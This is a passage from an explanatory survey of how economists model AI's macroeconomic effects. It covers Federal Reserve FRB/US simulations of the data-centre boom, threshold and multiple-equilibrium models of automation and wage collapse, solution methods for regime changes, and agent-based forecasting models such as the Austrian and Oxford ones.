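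Investors' optimism is also hard to measure. *AI Bubble*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, reports that in October 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 19.0 times expected earnings, slightly below its ten-year average of 19.1. But the earnings forecasts may themselves be too high, in which case the ratio would look normal even though stocks were overvalued.

### An AI boom in the Federal Reserve's model

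FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996, has 284 equations for households, firms, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, used the model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) to estimate how the US economy would differ without the AI boom.

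His first input is spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment above its 2015–22 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumes 75 percent of this excess went on imports. His second input is the rise in AI-related share prices, which makes households richer. The Fed follows a standard rule, raising interest rates when output exceeds potential or inflation rises. People form expectations from past patterns in the data, so news about what AI might do later has no direct effect on them.

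| Effect by the end of the period | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and share prices, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, excess spending steady at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, excess spending rising by a further 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

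The effects are small mainly because of imports. A chip imported from Taiwan raises US investment and US imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing directly to GDP. Domestic producers receive only about 0.3 percent of GDP, which is close to the total effect in the first row.

When the boom arrived, the Fed already considered the economy fully employed, and inflation was above its target. Part of the extra demand pushes output above potential, which adds to inflation and leads the Fed to raise interest rates. Higher rates hold back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove the cause.

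If the boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, FRB/US would produce roughly the same effects in reverse, but faster. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which is far from a recession. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates a similarly small effect from lower spending. It expects a 10 percent annual drop in AI spending to take about 0.1 percent off GDP growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

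Furman leaves out any productivity gain from AI, including the output of the new data centres. This omission probably matters little up to 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds only small effects on productivity and jobs so far. The omission could matter a lot for 2028, since higher potential output would lower inflation and allow lower interest rates. The simulation also has no automation of tasks, so it cannot show a falling labour share.

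The near-symmetry is a more serious limitation for anyone worried about a crash. FRB/US has share prices and interest rates, but no banks that run short of capital and stop lending. A user could add a jump in companies' borrowing costs, but would have to choose its size.

### What would start, spread and stop a downturn

| | *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* | Caballero | Furman's simulations |
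|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | AI replaces well-paid workers faster than new tasks appear | Investors lower their expectations before enough capital exists | Data-centre spending and AI share prices fall |
| What spreads it | Lower pay reduces sales, and firms automate faster | Lower valuations reduce investment, and capital wears out | Lower production and household wealth reduce spending |
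| What would stop it | Large, quick transfers to households, or more new tasks | Optimism that lasts longer, or temporary support for investment | Lower interest rates |

A collapse in AI investment would be harmful in the second and third columns, but it might help in the first, because AI would improve more slowly and displace fewer people. The remedies also differ. In Chen's simulations, transfers equal to 10 percent of income keep the labour share above 40 percent if they start within six months, but new programmes typically take one to three years to set up. Caballero's boom needs support before the crash. Caballero notes that support just large enough to keep investment going would cost less than exuberance, which has to start too high because it fades.

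Caballero and Furman also disagree about whether owners of capital consume more or less during the boom, which economists can check now. Owners consume less in Caballero's model, because the extra investment has to come out of their spending, but more in FRB/US, because their shares have risen. Recent US experience fits Furman better. CBS News quotes a Capital Economics economist who attributes part of the growth in consumer spending to richer households' gains on AI shares. Imports help explain the difference, since a country that buys its chips abroad can invest more without immediately consuming less.

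None of the three simulations includes lenders with limited capital, and past crashes suggest this matters. US consumption fell by only 0.3 percent in the 2001 recession, which followed a dot-com boom financed largely by shareholders. It fell by 5 percent in 2007–09, when banks and other lenders lost heavily on mortgages. AI companies first paid for data centres mostly out of profits, but Columbia Business School reports that they increasingly rely on private credit firms and complex financing structures. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the investment needed will be up to 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with debt financing a growing share. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, sees little sign so far of financial fragility that could affect the whole economy. If he is right, Furman's mild slowdown is a reasonable estimate for a crash in 2026, but it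 would become less reliable with each year of borrowing.

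## Representing a sudden change of regime

In a change of regime, the economy starts to work differently. For example, living standards that were flat for centuries begin to rise, or wages stop rising with output. A financial crash changes prices and incomes, but the economy usually works as it did before once it recovers. Economists use "change of regime" for four kinds of change, and a model that can produce one may be unable to produce the others.

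| Kind of change | What a model can generate | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Firms switch to a newly cheaper technology | The date and speed of the switch | The cost of the new technology and how fast it falls |
| Growth passes a threshold and sustains itself | Whether growth fades or continues | Output per machine, saving and wear |
| The economy jumps between two possible equilibria | Both outcomes, and the conditions under which both can occur | People's expectations, or a shock that selects one outcome |
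| Laws or institutions change | The effects of the new rules | Usually the rules themselves and their date |

### A new technology becomes cheap enough

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) models the industrial revolution as a switch between two ways of making the same good. Farms use land, capital and labour, while factories need only capital and labour. Both become more productive at steady rates. Better living standards at first make the population grow faster. The figures below come from the 1998 draft, not the final version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2002.

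At first only farms operate. Better farming feeds more people, who have to share the same land, so the wage and the return on capital stay constant. Factories open once

factory productivity > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

where r is the rental cost of capital, w is the wage, and 0.4 and 0.6 are the weights of capital and labour in a factory. The right-hand side is the productivity at which a factory just covers its costs. It stays the same in the farm economy while factory productivity keeps rising, so the switch has to come eventually. Land then matters less and less, and growth in output per worker approaches 2 percent a year.

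No parameter changes at the switch, and the model has only one equilibrium path. The change is slow, taking three generations of 35 years before farms use less than 1 percent of capital and labour. One weakness is that factory technology improves for centuries before anyone builds a factory, whereas real technologies often improve because firms use them and pay for better versions.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, apply similar logic to AI, but in their model people have to build it. AI can replace one group of workers, such as customer-service staff. Another group, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. A third group, such as nurses, neither builds AI nor can be replaced by it. Firms use no AI until its productivity reaches one threshold, and above a second, higher threshold AI does all the replaceable work in ordinary production.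 Between the two thresholds, replacement is gradual because AI companies have to attract engineers from other firms, which raises the cost of AI.

In the paper's illustrative example, the three groups are equally large and equally important, and building AI takes engineers and replaceable workers in equal measure. Adoption starts when AI productivity reaches 2 and is complete at about 3.5. According to the paper's equations, output rises by 10 percent between these points and engineers' pay rises by 65 percent, while replaceable workers' pay falls by 45 percent. All wages then grow with output again, but AI productivity has to rise another sixfold before replaceable workers earn what they did when adoption started.

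Who can build AI determines whether the switch is sudden. If replaceable workers could build it without engineers, the switch would happen all at once and leave relative pay unchanged. If only engineers could build it, the switch would never finish, and replaceable workers' pay would keep falling. A policy's effect can also depend on the phase. Retraining replaceable workers as engineers narrows the pay gap before and after the transition, but not during it, because cheaper engineers then also make AI cheaper.

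### Growth begins to sustain itself

The explosion condition for research is one threshold for self-sustaining growth. A simpler one applies to machines that build more machines. Suppose machines do all the work in a sector, and each unit of capital produces a units of output a year. Solow's rule for capital, with saving rate s and depreciation rate δ, then gives

growth rate of capital = s × a − δ

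With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital grows only if a is above 0.20. The table starts from a capital stock of 100.

| Output per unit of capital (a) | Growth per year | Capital after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −1.25% | 53 |
| 0.19 | −0.25% | 88 |
| 0.21 | +0.25% | 113 |
| 0.40 | +5% | 1,147 |

Crossing the threshold determines whether growth can continue indefinitely, but it would be hard to notice at the time because an improvement from 0.19 to 0.21 raises growth by only half a percentage point.

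If people can also work in the sector, and each worker produces as much as one unit of capital, capital settles at three units per worker when a is 0.15, instead of shrinking to nothing. When a is 0.40, growth still approaches 5 percent, because the workers' share of the sector's output becomes tiny.

The threshold also depends on saving. The far-sighted household in the earlier interest-rate example saves much more when machines do all the work, so the threshold there is only 0.06.

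In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman define "breakaway" as the threshold at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to maintain both and pay for the next step of automation without using workers' savings.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 50 and the owners of machines and AI receive the other 50, of which 35 comes from machines and 15 from AI. The owners save 40 percent of their income, or 20, but the automation programme costs 24, so workers' savings have to cover the other 4. Automation then lowers output to 98 but raises income from AI to 27. Machines still bring in 35 percent of output, so the owners receive about 61 in total and save about 24.5. This is enough to fund the whole programme, so the economy has reached breakaway even though output has fallen.

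In the model, more automation can lower output when AI labour is still scarce or weak compared with human labour. Firms that compare costs task by task would have little reason to automate then, but Edhan and Hellman assume a minimum pace of automation. The result therefore fits best where investors or governments push automation for reasons other than cost.

Breakaway may also be temporary. If the required pace stays the same, each further step costs five times as much when AI does 90 percent of tasks as when it does half. For breakaway to last, the owners' savings then have to grow at least as fast as the cost of the programme. Saving rates are fixed for each type of income, but if owners saved more as they got richer, as in Caballero's model, breakaway would probably be easier to sustain.

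Steady automation of tasks can cause a sudden loss of jobs. Suppose a job has five essential tasks, and a person keeps it until AI can do all five. If the automated tasks are spread randomly across jobs, 97 percent of such jobs still need a person when AI can do half of all tasks. That share falls to 41 percent when AI can do 90 percent of tasks, and to 5 percent when it can do 99 percent.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

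*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, adds a threshold for wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do. In the model, one unit of capital does as much work as one worker in any task that machines can do. People earn more than machines as long as they are scarce in the remaining tasks. They lose this advantage once

share of tasks automated ≥ capital ÷ (capital + labour)

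Beyond this point, the remaining tasks don't provide enough useful work for everyone. Some people go back to automated tasks, where they earn only what it costs to have a machine do the same work, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to that level.

The model starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so the threshold is 82 percent of tasks. The table, calculated from the paper's equations, shows what happens if the capital stock stays fixed.

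| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Investment can prevent this fall, as in the ten-task example. The outcome depends on whether capital grows faster than the remaining human tasks disappear. The next table shows long-run wage growth for an endless range of ever harder tasks. The far-sighted household in the paper can make capital grow by up to 18 percent a year. With a fixed saving rate of 25 percent and the paper's depreciation rate of 10 percent, capital can grow by at most 2.5 percent a year.

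| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wage growth, far-sighted household | Wage growth, 25 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 10% | Wages collapse |
| 15% | 6% | Wages collapse |
| 20% | Wages collapse | Wages collapse |

Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks in a typical year after 1950. At twice that pace, wages would eventually collapse if people saved 25 percent of output, but the far-sighted household could prevent a collapse even at ten times the estimated pace. The comparison is rough because automation is the only source of technical progress in this model.

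Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with the far-sighted household. As Korinek's later summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains, they differ mainly in how complex human tasks are:

- **Business as usual.** There are always harder tasks left for people, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Output and wages grow by about 2 percent a year.
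- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before machines can do everything. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks and wages collapse, but some very hard tasks remain. By about year nine there is enough capital to make people scarce again, and wages start to recover.

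The model produces the collapse, but its timing depends on the assumed 5 and 20 years, which come from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The optimistic scenario is also fragile. If a natural resource in fixed supply earns 10 percent of income, wages under business as usual peak after about 10 years, and people lose their advantage over machines after 25. This happens because automation continues while the scarce resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating.

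### Two outcomes from the same starting point

In a model with two equilibria, the same technology and preferences can lead to either one. Caballero's low- and high-capital economies are one example. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes another, in which service firms choose between keeping a human team that uses AI and automating much of the team's work. A firm with a full team earns more from each extra customer but must pay its staff even when business is slow, whereas an automated firm rents AI only when it has orders.

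The firms face a coordination problem because each pays its own staff, who spend their wages mostly at other firms. In the paper's central example, a full team costs 100 and automation saves 37.5 of that. A full team earns an extra 39.2 if all other firms keep their teams, but only 35.7 if they all automate, because the market shrinks. Each firm therefore keeps its team if all the others do and automates if they all automate. The tipping point comes when 52 percent of firms keep their teams. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, by contrast, a firm gains from automating whatever the others do.

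Firms that look ahead care about what others will do next. Suppose they discount the future at 5 percent a year, can change their decision every two years on average, and pay nothing to switch. According to the paper's formulas, whenever between 8 and 99 percent of firms have full teams, firms could either automate or rebuild their teams. They do whichever they expect others to do, which makes the expectation come true.

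A forecaster needs one outcome, so Banerjee and Wang add a publicly visible measure of business conditions that drifts at random. Conditions sometimes become so favourable that every firm would keep its team whatever the others did, or so unfavourable that every firm would automate. Near the favourable extreme, firms keep their teams because they know that conditions may soon lead all the others to do so. This makes keeping a team worthwhile in slightly worse conditions too, and the reasoning repeats from there. The same reasoning, starting from the unfavourable extreme, leads firms to automate in slightly better conditions. The two arguments meet at a single boundary between keeping teams and automating, which leaves one equilibrium for each path of business conditions.

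If firms can change their decisions very often, each makes the choice that would pay best if half the others kept their teams, which economists call the risk-dominant choice. In the central example the tipping point is just above half, so firms automate. But if automation saved 37.4 percent of payroll instead of 37.5, they would keep their teams. No real data are accurate enough to support a forecast that depends on a tenth of a percentage point. The argument also holds only if the random conditions can reach both extremes and switching is free.

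Both equilibria exist only if automation displaces between about 36 and 39 percent of a team. That range shrinks by almost two thirds at the highest wage response tested in the paper, because lower wages make teams cheaper to keep. It also shrinks if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs. In the paper, these numbers are an illustration rather than estimates. They show that self-fulfilling automation is possible but give little reason to expect it across a whole economy.

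The policy advice also depends on expectations. If every firm has automated, a subsidy of about 1.8 percent of the original payroll is enough to get firms to start rebuilding their teams. If firms are optimistic, the government could stop paying once 52 percent of them have rebuilt. To rule out a self-fulfilling return to automation, it would have to keep paying until nearly all of them had rebuilt, given the discount rate and timing above.

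### Changes in the rules

Most growth models cannot generate a new law or institution, because nobody in them votes, legislates or lobbies. Hansen and Prescott leave out institutions that block new technology, which is why the industrial revolution is inevitable in their model. They suggest that policies and institutions may explain why the actual one began in England instead of China, where useful knowledge may have been more advanced. In their model, a policy that held factory productivity down far enough could delay or prevent the switch.

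Modellers usually compare an economy under two sets of rules. Jackson and Kanik compare competition among AI producers with a monopoly. The monopolist charges more for AI, so adoption is slower, replaceable workers lose less and total output is lower. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves jobs such as priest and judge for people. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything.

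A model can generate the date of a change if the modeller adds a rule for when politicians act. For example, the government might introduce wage subsidies once unemployment exceeds 8 percent, a level it would pass before 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. But the modeller then needs evidence about how governments respond to unemployment caused by AI, and there is very little. Firms may also act before the rule takes effect, for instance by automating early to avoid an expected tax.

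### Solving a model with a break in it

Economists often solve DSGE models by linear approximation. They find the steady state, where the economy would stay without new shocks, and replace each curved relationship with a straight line that has the same slope at that point. This works for small shocks, but it can fail badly when the regime changes.

In Korinek and Suh's model with fixed capital, a linear approximation around the starting point predicts that wages will fall by 14 percent by the time machines do 82 percent of tasks, but the exact solution is a fall of 64 percent. If an economy has two steady states, an approximation around one of them can't show the other. In Hansen and Prescott's model, for example, nobody uses factories in the farm economy's steady state, so a small improvement in factory technology has no effect there. A linear model extends that zero effect to improvements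 of any size, so it never produces an industrial revolution.

Instead, Hansen and Prescott use a shooting algorithm. They guess the initial price of land and simulate the economy forward. The guess was too low if the land price eventually turns negative, and too high if land becomes so expensive that households have nothing left to invest in capital. They narrow the range until they find a price that leads to neither outcome. Because they search for only one number, they can also check that there is only one equilibrium.

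A modeller also has to decide what people know about the coming change. There are three common assumptions:

- **Perfect foresight.** Everyone knows the whole future path from the start, as in Hansen and Prescott's model.
- **A surprise shock.** Nobody expects the change, but once it happens everyone knows the whole new path.
- **Markov switching.** The economy moves between regimes at random, and everyone knows the probability of each move.

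An invented example shows how much the choice matters. An office building earns $5 million a year, which will fall to $1 million once AI replaces its tenants' staff. Investors require a 5 percent return, so the building is worth $100 million if it earns $5 million a year forever, and $20 million after the change. The change comes after ten years in the first two rows of the table, and has a 10 percent chance of happening each year in the third.

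| Assumption | Value today | What happens to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | $51 million | It falls gradually to $20 million |
| Surprise shock | $100 million | It stays at $100 million, then drops to $20 million |
| Markov switching | $47 million | It stays at $47 million, then drops to $20 million |

A bank that had lent $60 million against the building would be in trouble today under the first and third assumptions. Under the second, it would look safe for ten years and then lose heavily. Perfect foresight suits slow changes that people can see coming, but it can greatly overstate how well they prepare, as GATE's enormous early investment shows. A surprise shock is useful for testing how an economy copes with an unexpected event, but it describes AI progress poorly because investors already discuss that progress every day. Modeling it as a series of such shocks would mean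 assuming that people never learn to expect the next one.

Markov switching is the only one of the three that lets people prepare for a change that may never come. But it requires a probability of switching, which is very hard to estimate from past data. If an economy has gone 150 years without a switch, the simplest estimate is that switches never happen. Yet if the chance were a constant 2 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no switch in 150 years, and a 45 percent chance of seeing one in the next 30. For AI, the yearly chance probably also changes as the technology improves.

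The basic version of Markov switching also treats the date of the change as pure chance, whereas in the threshold models above the date depends on how much capital people have built. Representing this dependence usually requires a global solution, which calculates people's best choices for every combination of conditions instead of only near one point. If each condition can take 20 values, two conditions give 400 combinations and six give 64 million. Models with a regime change are therefore often much simpler than central-bank models.

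### Parameters nobody has observed

A better solution method does not help if the data contain no information about the new regime. Suppose two economists in a farm economy agree that factories need to become twice as productive before anyone will build one. One thinks factory productivity grows by 1.2 percent a year, roughly Hansen and Prescott's value, and the other thinks 0.6 percent. The first expects factories in 58 years and long-run growth in living standards of 2 percent a year, while the second expects factories in 116 years and growth of 1 percent.

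Both theories predict almost the same output, wages and population until shortly before the switch, because nobody uses a factory yet. Centuries of farm data would therefore fit both equally well. Land prices might differ earlier, because buyers who expect factories soon would pay less for land. But those prices would reflect buyers' beliefs about factories, which might be wrong.

Hansen and Prescott avoid this problem because both of their regimes have already happened. They choose the farm parameters to match England before 1800 and the factory parameters to match industrial economies after the Second World War. Full automation has not happened, so a model of it has no data from the second regime to match.

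Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital is equally productive in every task machines can do, including those they haven't yet taken over. At full automation, each unit then produces 0.5 units of output a year, and an economy with a far-sighted household grows by 18 percent. If the last tasks need much more equipment and the figure is only 0.3, growth is 8 percent. With a saving rate of 25 percent instead, the same drop in productivity lowers growth from 2.5 percent to zero. Data from today's economy can't show which figure is right, because people still do the last tasks.

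Engineers can measure some of the missing numbers before the regime changes. For example, they can test how much computing power AI needs for a task that people still do, which gives a cost for the technology before any firm uses it. They can't test how much households would save in an economy growing by 18 percent a year, so a modeller needs to run the model with a wide range of saving rates.

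## Models that drop the assumption of equilibrium

Agent-based models don't have to solve for people's best choices, a step that keeps most models of a regime change small. Each simulated household, firm and bank follows rules instead. The computer runs the economy forward one period at a time, and goods can go unsold.

### A slump, quarter by quarter

The discussion of weak demand used an invented economy in which workers spend all their wages and other spending stays at 40. When capital's share of income rises to 45 percent, output falls from 100 to 88.9. This calculation assumes spending always equals output, so it doesn't show how firms discover they are producing too much.

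Suppose instead that prices are fixed, and that each quarter firms produce what customers wanted in the previous quarter, minus any goods left over:

| Quarter | Goods produced | Wages paid | Goods customers want | Goods left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 90 | 49.5 | 89.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 84 | 46.2 | 86.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 45.6 | 85.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 86.7 | 0 |

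In the first quarter, firms record a profit of 45, with 40 in cash and 5 in unsold goods. They then cut production to 90, so wages and sales fall again. Output drops to 82.9, well below the equilibrium, while firms sell off old stock. By the fifth quarter they have too little to sell and turn some customers away, so they expand, and output climbs towards 88.9.

Output stays at 85.6 permanently if the rule is slightly different and firms look only at what they sold, ignoring the customers they turned away. Real firms might then raise their prices, but the modeller would have to write a rule for that too.

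Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, apply the method to Austria, with one simulated agent for each person and business. A quarter has five steps:

1. **Expectations.** Firms and households forecast growth and inflation with a statistical rule that predicts the next value from the last one. They re-estimate the rule every quarter.
2. **Plans.** Firms use these forecasts to set prices and production. The computer draws random changes in exports, imports and government spending.
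3. **Loans and jobs.** The bank lends unless a firm's debts are too high or its own capital is too low. Firms take turns, in random order, to pick from the people who apply for jobs.
4. **Production and shopping.** Firms in 62 industries combine labour, machines and materials in fixed proportions. Customers are more likely to visit firms that are large or cheap, and they buy until their budget or the goods run out.
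5. **Accounts.** Every payment leaves one account and enters another, and debts and unsold goods carry over to the next quarter. A firm that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and the bank writes off the loan.

Economists call models with such complete accounts stock-flow consistent. The computer repeats the simulation 500 times with different random draws and averages the results.

A CGE model solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. In the Austrian model, supply and demand usually end up close, but they don't have to be equal.

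### Debt, crises and differences between people

In *Quantitative agent-based models*, Farmer (2025) argues that agent-based models can represent things that equilibrium models leave out or simplify. His review mostly covers his own work, and he has an interest in the models' success because he helped found a company that builds them.

He argues that crises can arise inside the model. In the Austrian model, a bankrupt firm stops paying its workers and suppliers, who then spend less. Its bank also takes a loss and can lend less, which can push other firms into bankruptcy. Some equilibrium models also include limits on borrowing and lending, but they usually need an outside shock to start a crisis.

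Farmer and three co-authors built a much smaller model that needs no such shock. A bank buys shares with borrowed money, and a fund buys shares when they look cheap. The bank follows a standard rule for managing risk, which lets it borrow more when prices have recently been calm, and its purchases push share prices up. Eventually its debts are so large that a small fall in prices forces it to sell, which lowers prices further. If the bank judges risk from the past two years of prices, the cycle takes about ten years, and it continues even if nothing outside the market changes.

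Share prices in this model always balance supply and demand, and the crashes come from the bank's belief that the recent past is a good guide to risk. When Farmer and a co-author presented the model, a discussant objected that the crashes would disappear if the bank had rational expectations, that is, if its forecasts made the best use of all available information. Farmer answers that few investors before 2008 understood what was about to happen. "Dropping equilibrium" can mean dropping market clearing, accurate expectations or both, so a modeller should say which.

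Housing is a better example of a market that does not clear. Sellers typically start about 5 percent above the price of similar homes and cut the price by about 10 percent if the house has not sold after about a month. Prices therefore respond slowly, and at times during the housing bubble of the 2000s there were more than ten times as many buyers as sellers.

Farmer and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 households with different incomes and wealth in Washington, DC, from 1997 to 2010. They set the parameters from census, mortgage and property records without fitting them to the house prices they wanted to explain. The model produced a bubble of roughly the right size. The bubble almost disappeared when banks in the simulation kept lending on 1997 terms, but holding interest rates constant only made it smaller. They fed in the actual changes in lending terms and migration each year, so the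 results are evidence about what caused the bubble but don't prove that they could have predicted it.

Agent-based models have the practical advantage that a laptop can simulate millions of different households, because the model follows only the combinations of conditions that occur in each simulation. A modeller could give each household its own job, savings and mortgage, which matters if AI harms some occupations much more than others.

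### Assuming that plans fit together

In equilibrium, everyone's plans are compatible by definition. Howitt (2024), in *Towards a disequilibrated macroeconomics*, argues that a model that is always in equilibrium therefore assumes away most coordination problems, including those behind recessions and unemployment. Models with several equilibria, such as Caballero's, show how coordination can fail, but Howitt objects that they do not determine which outcome the economy will reach. Banerjee and Wang add random business conditions to their model, which selects one outcome, but only under restrictive assumptions.

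An economy may also move away from an equilibrium even if it is the only one. Suppose inflation is 2 percent, and the central bank cuts its interest rate from 4 to 3 percent and keeps it there. In one equilibrium, people immediately expect inflation of 1 percent. The real interest rate stays at 2 percent, spending does not change, and inflation falls to 1 percent as expected.

But people who learn from experience would at first still expect 2 percent inflation. The real rate then falls to 1 percent, so they spend more and inflation rises. This raises expected inflation, which lowers the real rate again. Inflation keeps moving away from 1 percent until the central bank abandons the policy.

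Howitt argues that, in general, an equilibrium is unstable if a variable responds more than one for one to what people expect it to be. AI investment could behave this way. Suppose companies expect total investment to be $1 billion above its equilibrium level and therefore invest $1.2 billion above it. If they expect each year's result to continue, the gap grows to about $6 billion after ten years. A modeller who solves only for the equilibrium would miss this instability, so it helps to check whether people who learn from experience would ever reach the equilibrium.

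Learning leads players to equilibrium in some games but not in others. Farmer compares noughts and crosses, where children soon discover how to force a draw, with chess, where nobody has found the best strategy. In his work with co-authors on abstract games, players who learn by plausible rules often never reach an equilibrium when the game is complicated and one player's gain tends to be another's loss. Equilibrium is therefore a safer assumption for a household choosing between two brands than for AI companies guessing one another's next investments.

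### Forecasts of the Covid recession

The pandemic offered a test with a large shock. In April 2020, Poledna and colleagues used their model to estimate the effects of Austria's lockdown, which they assumed would last until mid-May. They predicted that GDP would fall by slightly more than 6 percent in 2020, and it fell by 6.6 percent.

The modellers entered much of the shock as data. They took the initial job losses in each industry from the employment service and the fall in trade from a consultancy's scenario, and they assumed that about 65 percent of companies would use the government's short-time work scheme. The simulation then calculated how the damage spread. *Die mittelfristigen Effekte der COVID-Krise für die österreichische Volkswirtschaft*, a presentation of the projections by Poledna, Rovenskaya and colleagues, lists the assumption that there would be no second wave of infections.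 Austria went back into lockdown that November, so part of the close match was probably luck.

Poledna and colleagues also tested forecasts from 39 starting dates between 2010 and 2019, before the pandemic. Their model predicted GDP about as accurately as a standard DSGE model and a simple rule that predicts the next value from the last one. This is respectable for a new kind of model, but it gives no reason to prefer the model for forecasting GDP in normal times. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) describes an Oxford model that adds a housing market and a more realistic population. Farmer says it is still an open question whether such models can outperform standard ones.

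Farmer's team also advised the British government during the pandemic. In May 2020 they predicted that GDP would be 21.5 percent lower in the second quarter, and the final figure was 22.1 percent. Their model followed 52 industries day by day, and each had to cut production if it ran short of workers, customers or essential inputs. Industry experts had identified which inputs each industry needed to keep producing for two months. A steel mill, for example, needs iron and coke but can operate without its canteen.

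Farmer says this is hardly an agent-based model, because nobody in it makes decisions and it has no prices. The forecast's success is better evidence for modelling supply chains in detail than for using rules of thumb. The forecast also worked partly because firms cannot change their production methods much in two months, but AI's effects over several years depend mainly on how firms change those methods.

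### Two models and one interest rate rise

Safar (2026), in *DSGE and Agent-Based Models in Monetary Policy Analysis*, compares how a simple model of each kind responds when the central bank unexpectedly raises its interest rate by 1 percentage point:

| | DSGE model | Agent-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in output | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| When output is lowest | First quarter | Tenth quarter |
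| Largest rise in unemployment | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

Safar attributes the deeper recession to bankruptcies, tighter credit and lost income, which the DSGE model leaves out. But the size of the gap is largely an input, because Safar set the agent-based model's response using amplification factors of 1.85 for output and 2.2 for unemployment, chosen to match the findings of larger models.

Even if the gap had come entirely from the simulation, it would show only that the two models differ. Deciding which is more accurate would require testing them against evidence on how far output falls after real interest rate rises, which the exercise does not do. Safar also writes that the Austrian model beat DSGE models in forecasting crises, but Poledna and colleagues compared the two only for 2010–19 and found no significant difference in how well they forecast GDP.

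### Objections and answers

Critics have long complained that agent-based models have so many parameters that a modeller can make them reproduce almost any pattern. Poledna and colleagues respond by taking most of their parameters directly from official statistics and testing the model on data they did not use to set it up. Farmer adds that DSGE models have a similar problem. A standard one has 40 or 50 free parameters, but the usual quarterly data contain so little information that one of his students compressed them to about 500 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph. Records of individual households and firms contain far more.

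This is a good answer about parameters but a weaker one about rules. In the invented slump, the two versions had identical parameters but different rules, and output ended at 88.9 in one and 85.6 in the other. Detailed records can help researchers choose between such rules, but only if they include the relevant behaviour, such as how firms respond after turning customers away.

The Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that behaviour changes with the policy regime, is more serious for AI. Households in the Austrian model spend about 94 percent of their disposable income on consumption, based on actual spending. Austrians who feared that AI would soon take their jobs might save much more. A model that kept the 94 percent figure would then underestimate how far demand fell before anyone lost a job.

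Farmer replies that some rules, such as copying whoever does best, adapt by themselves, and that regulators impose others. Where neither applies, he suggests training simulated people with a learning algorithm under the old conditions, training them again under the new ones, and letting them switch when the conditions change. He admits that it is unclear which of the many possible algorithms resemble real people.

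This method has two further difficulties when applied to AI. The modeller must already know what wages and prices people would face in an economy where machines do most of the work in order to train simulated people for it. And if the simulated people switch immediately to their new behaviour, the simulation skips the years in which real people would be learning what to do. Letting the simulated people learn while the economy changes would be more realistic, but the results would then depend heavily on how fast they learn.

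A DSGE model also makes it easier to judge whether a policy is worthwhile. Its households have explicit preferences, so an economist can calculate how much consumption they would give up to avoid a recession. A rule in an agent-based model, such as "spend 94 percent of income", doesn't show what people want. But the model can show how many households lose income and how much they lose, which may be more useful to a government planning transfers. The government still has to decide how to weigh one household's loss against another's gain.

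This advantage of DSGE models is smaller when one household stands for the whole population. Alan Kirman pointed out in 1992 that such a household can prefer one policy even if everyone it represents prefers another. DSGE models with several kinds of household reduce this problem.

### Agent-based models of AI

Agent-based models of AI's effects on a whole economy are still rare. Fofanah's simulation of AI systems applying for jobs is one, but it is small and keeps wages fixed. The "Keynes meeting Schumpeter" family of models from Pisa covers some of the same mechanisms. In them, new technology saves labour in existing work but also creates jobs through new products, and wages are both a cost to firms and a source of demand. These models usually describe a hypothetical economy, so their results cannot be used directly as forecasts for a particular country.

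The large forecasting models cannot yet represent the economy-wide effects of advanced AI. In the Austrian model, each industry uses labour and machines in fixed proportions, so firms never replace workers with AI, however cheap it gets. Firms invest only to replace worn-out capital, which rules out a boom in data centres. Growth over two or three years comes mainly from firms' expectations, which can be self-fulfilling because firms expand when they expect growth. The model has no research sector, so it cannot be used to study whether AI will speed up long-run growth.

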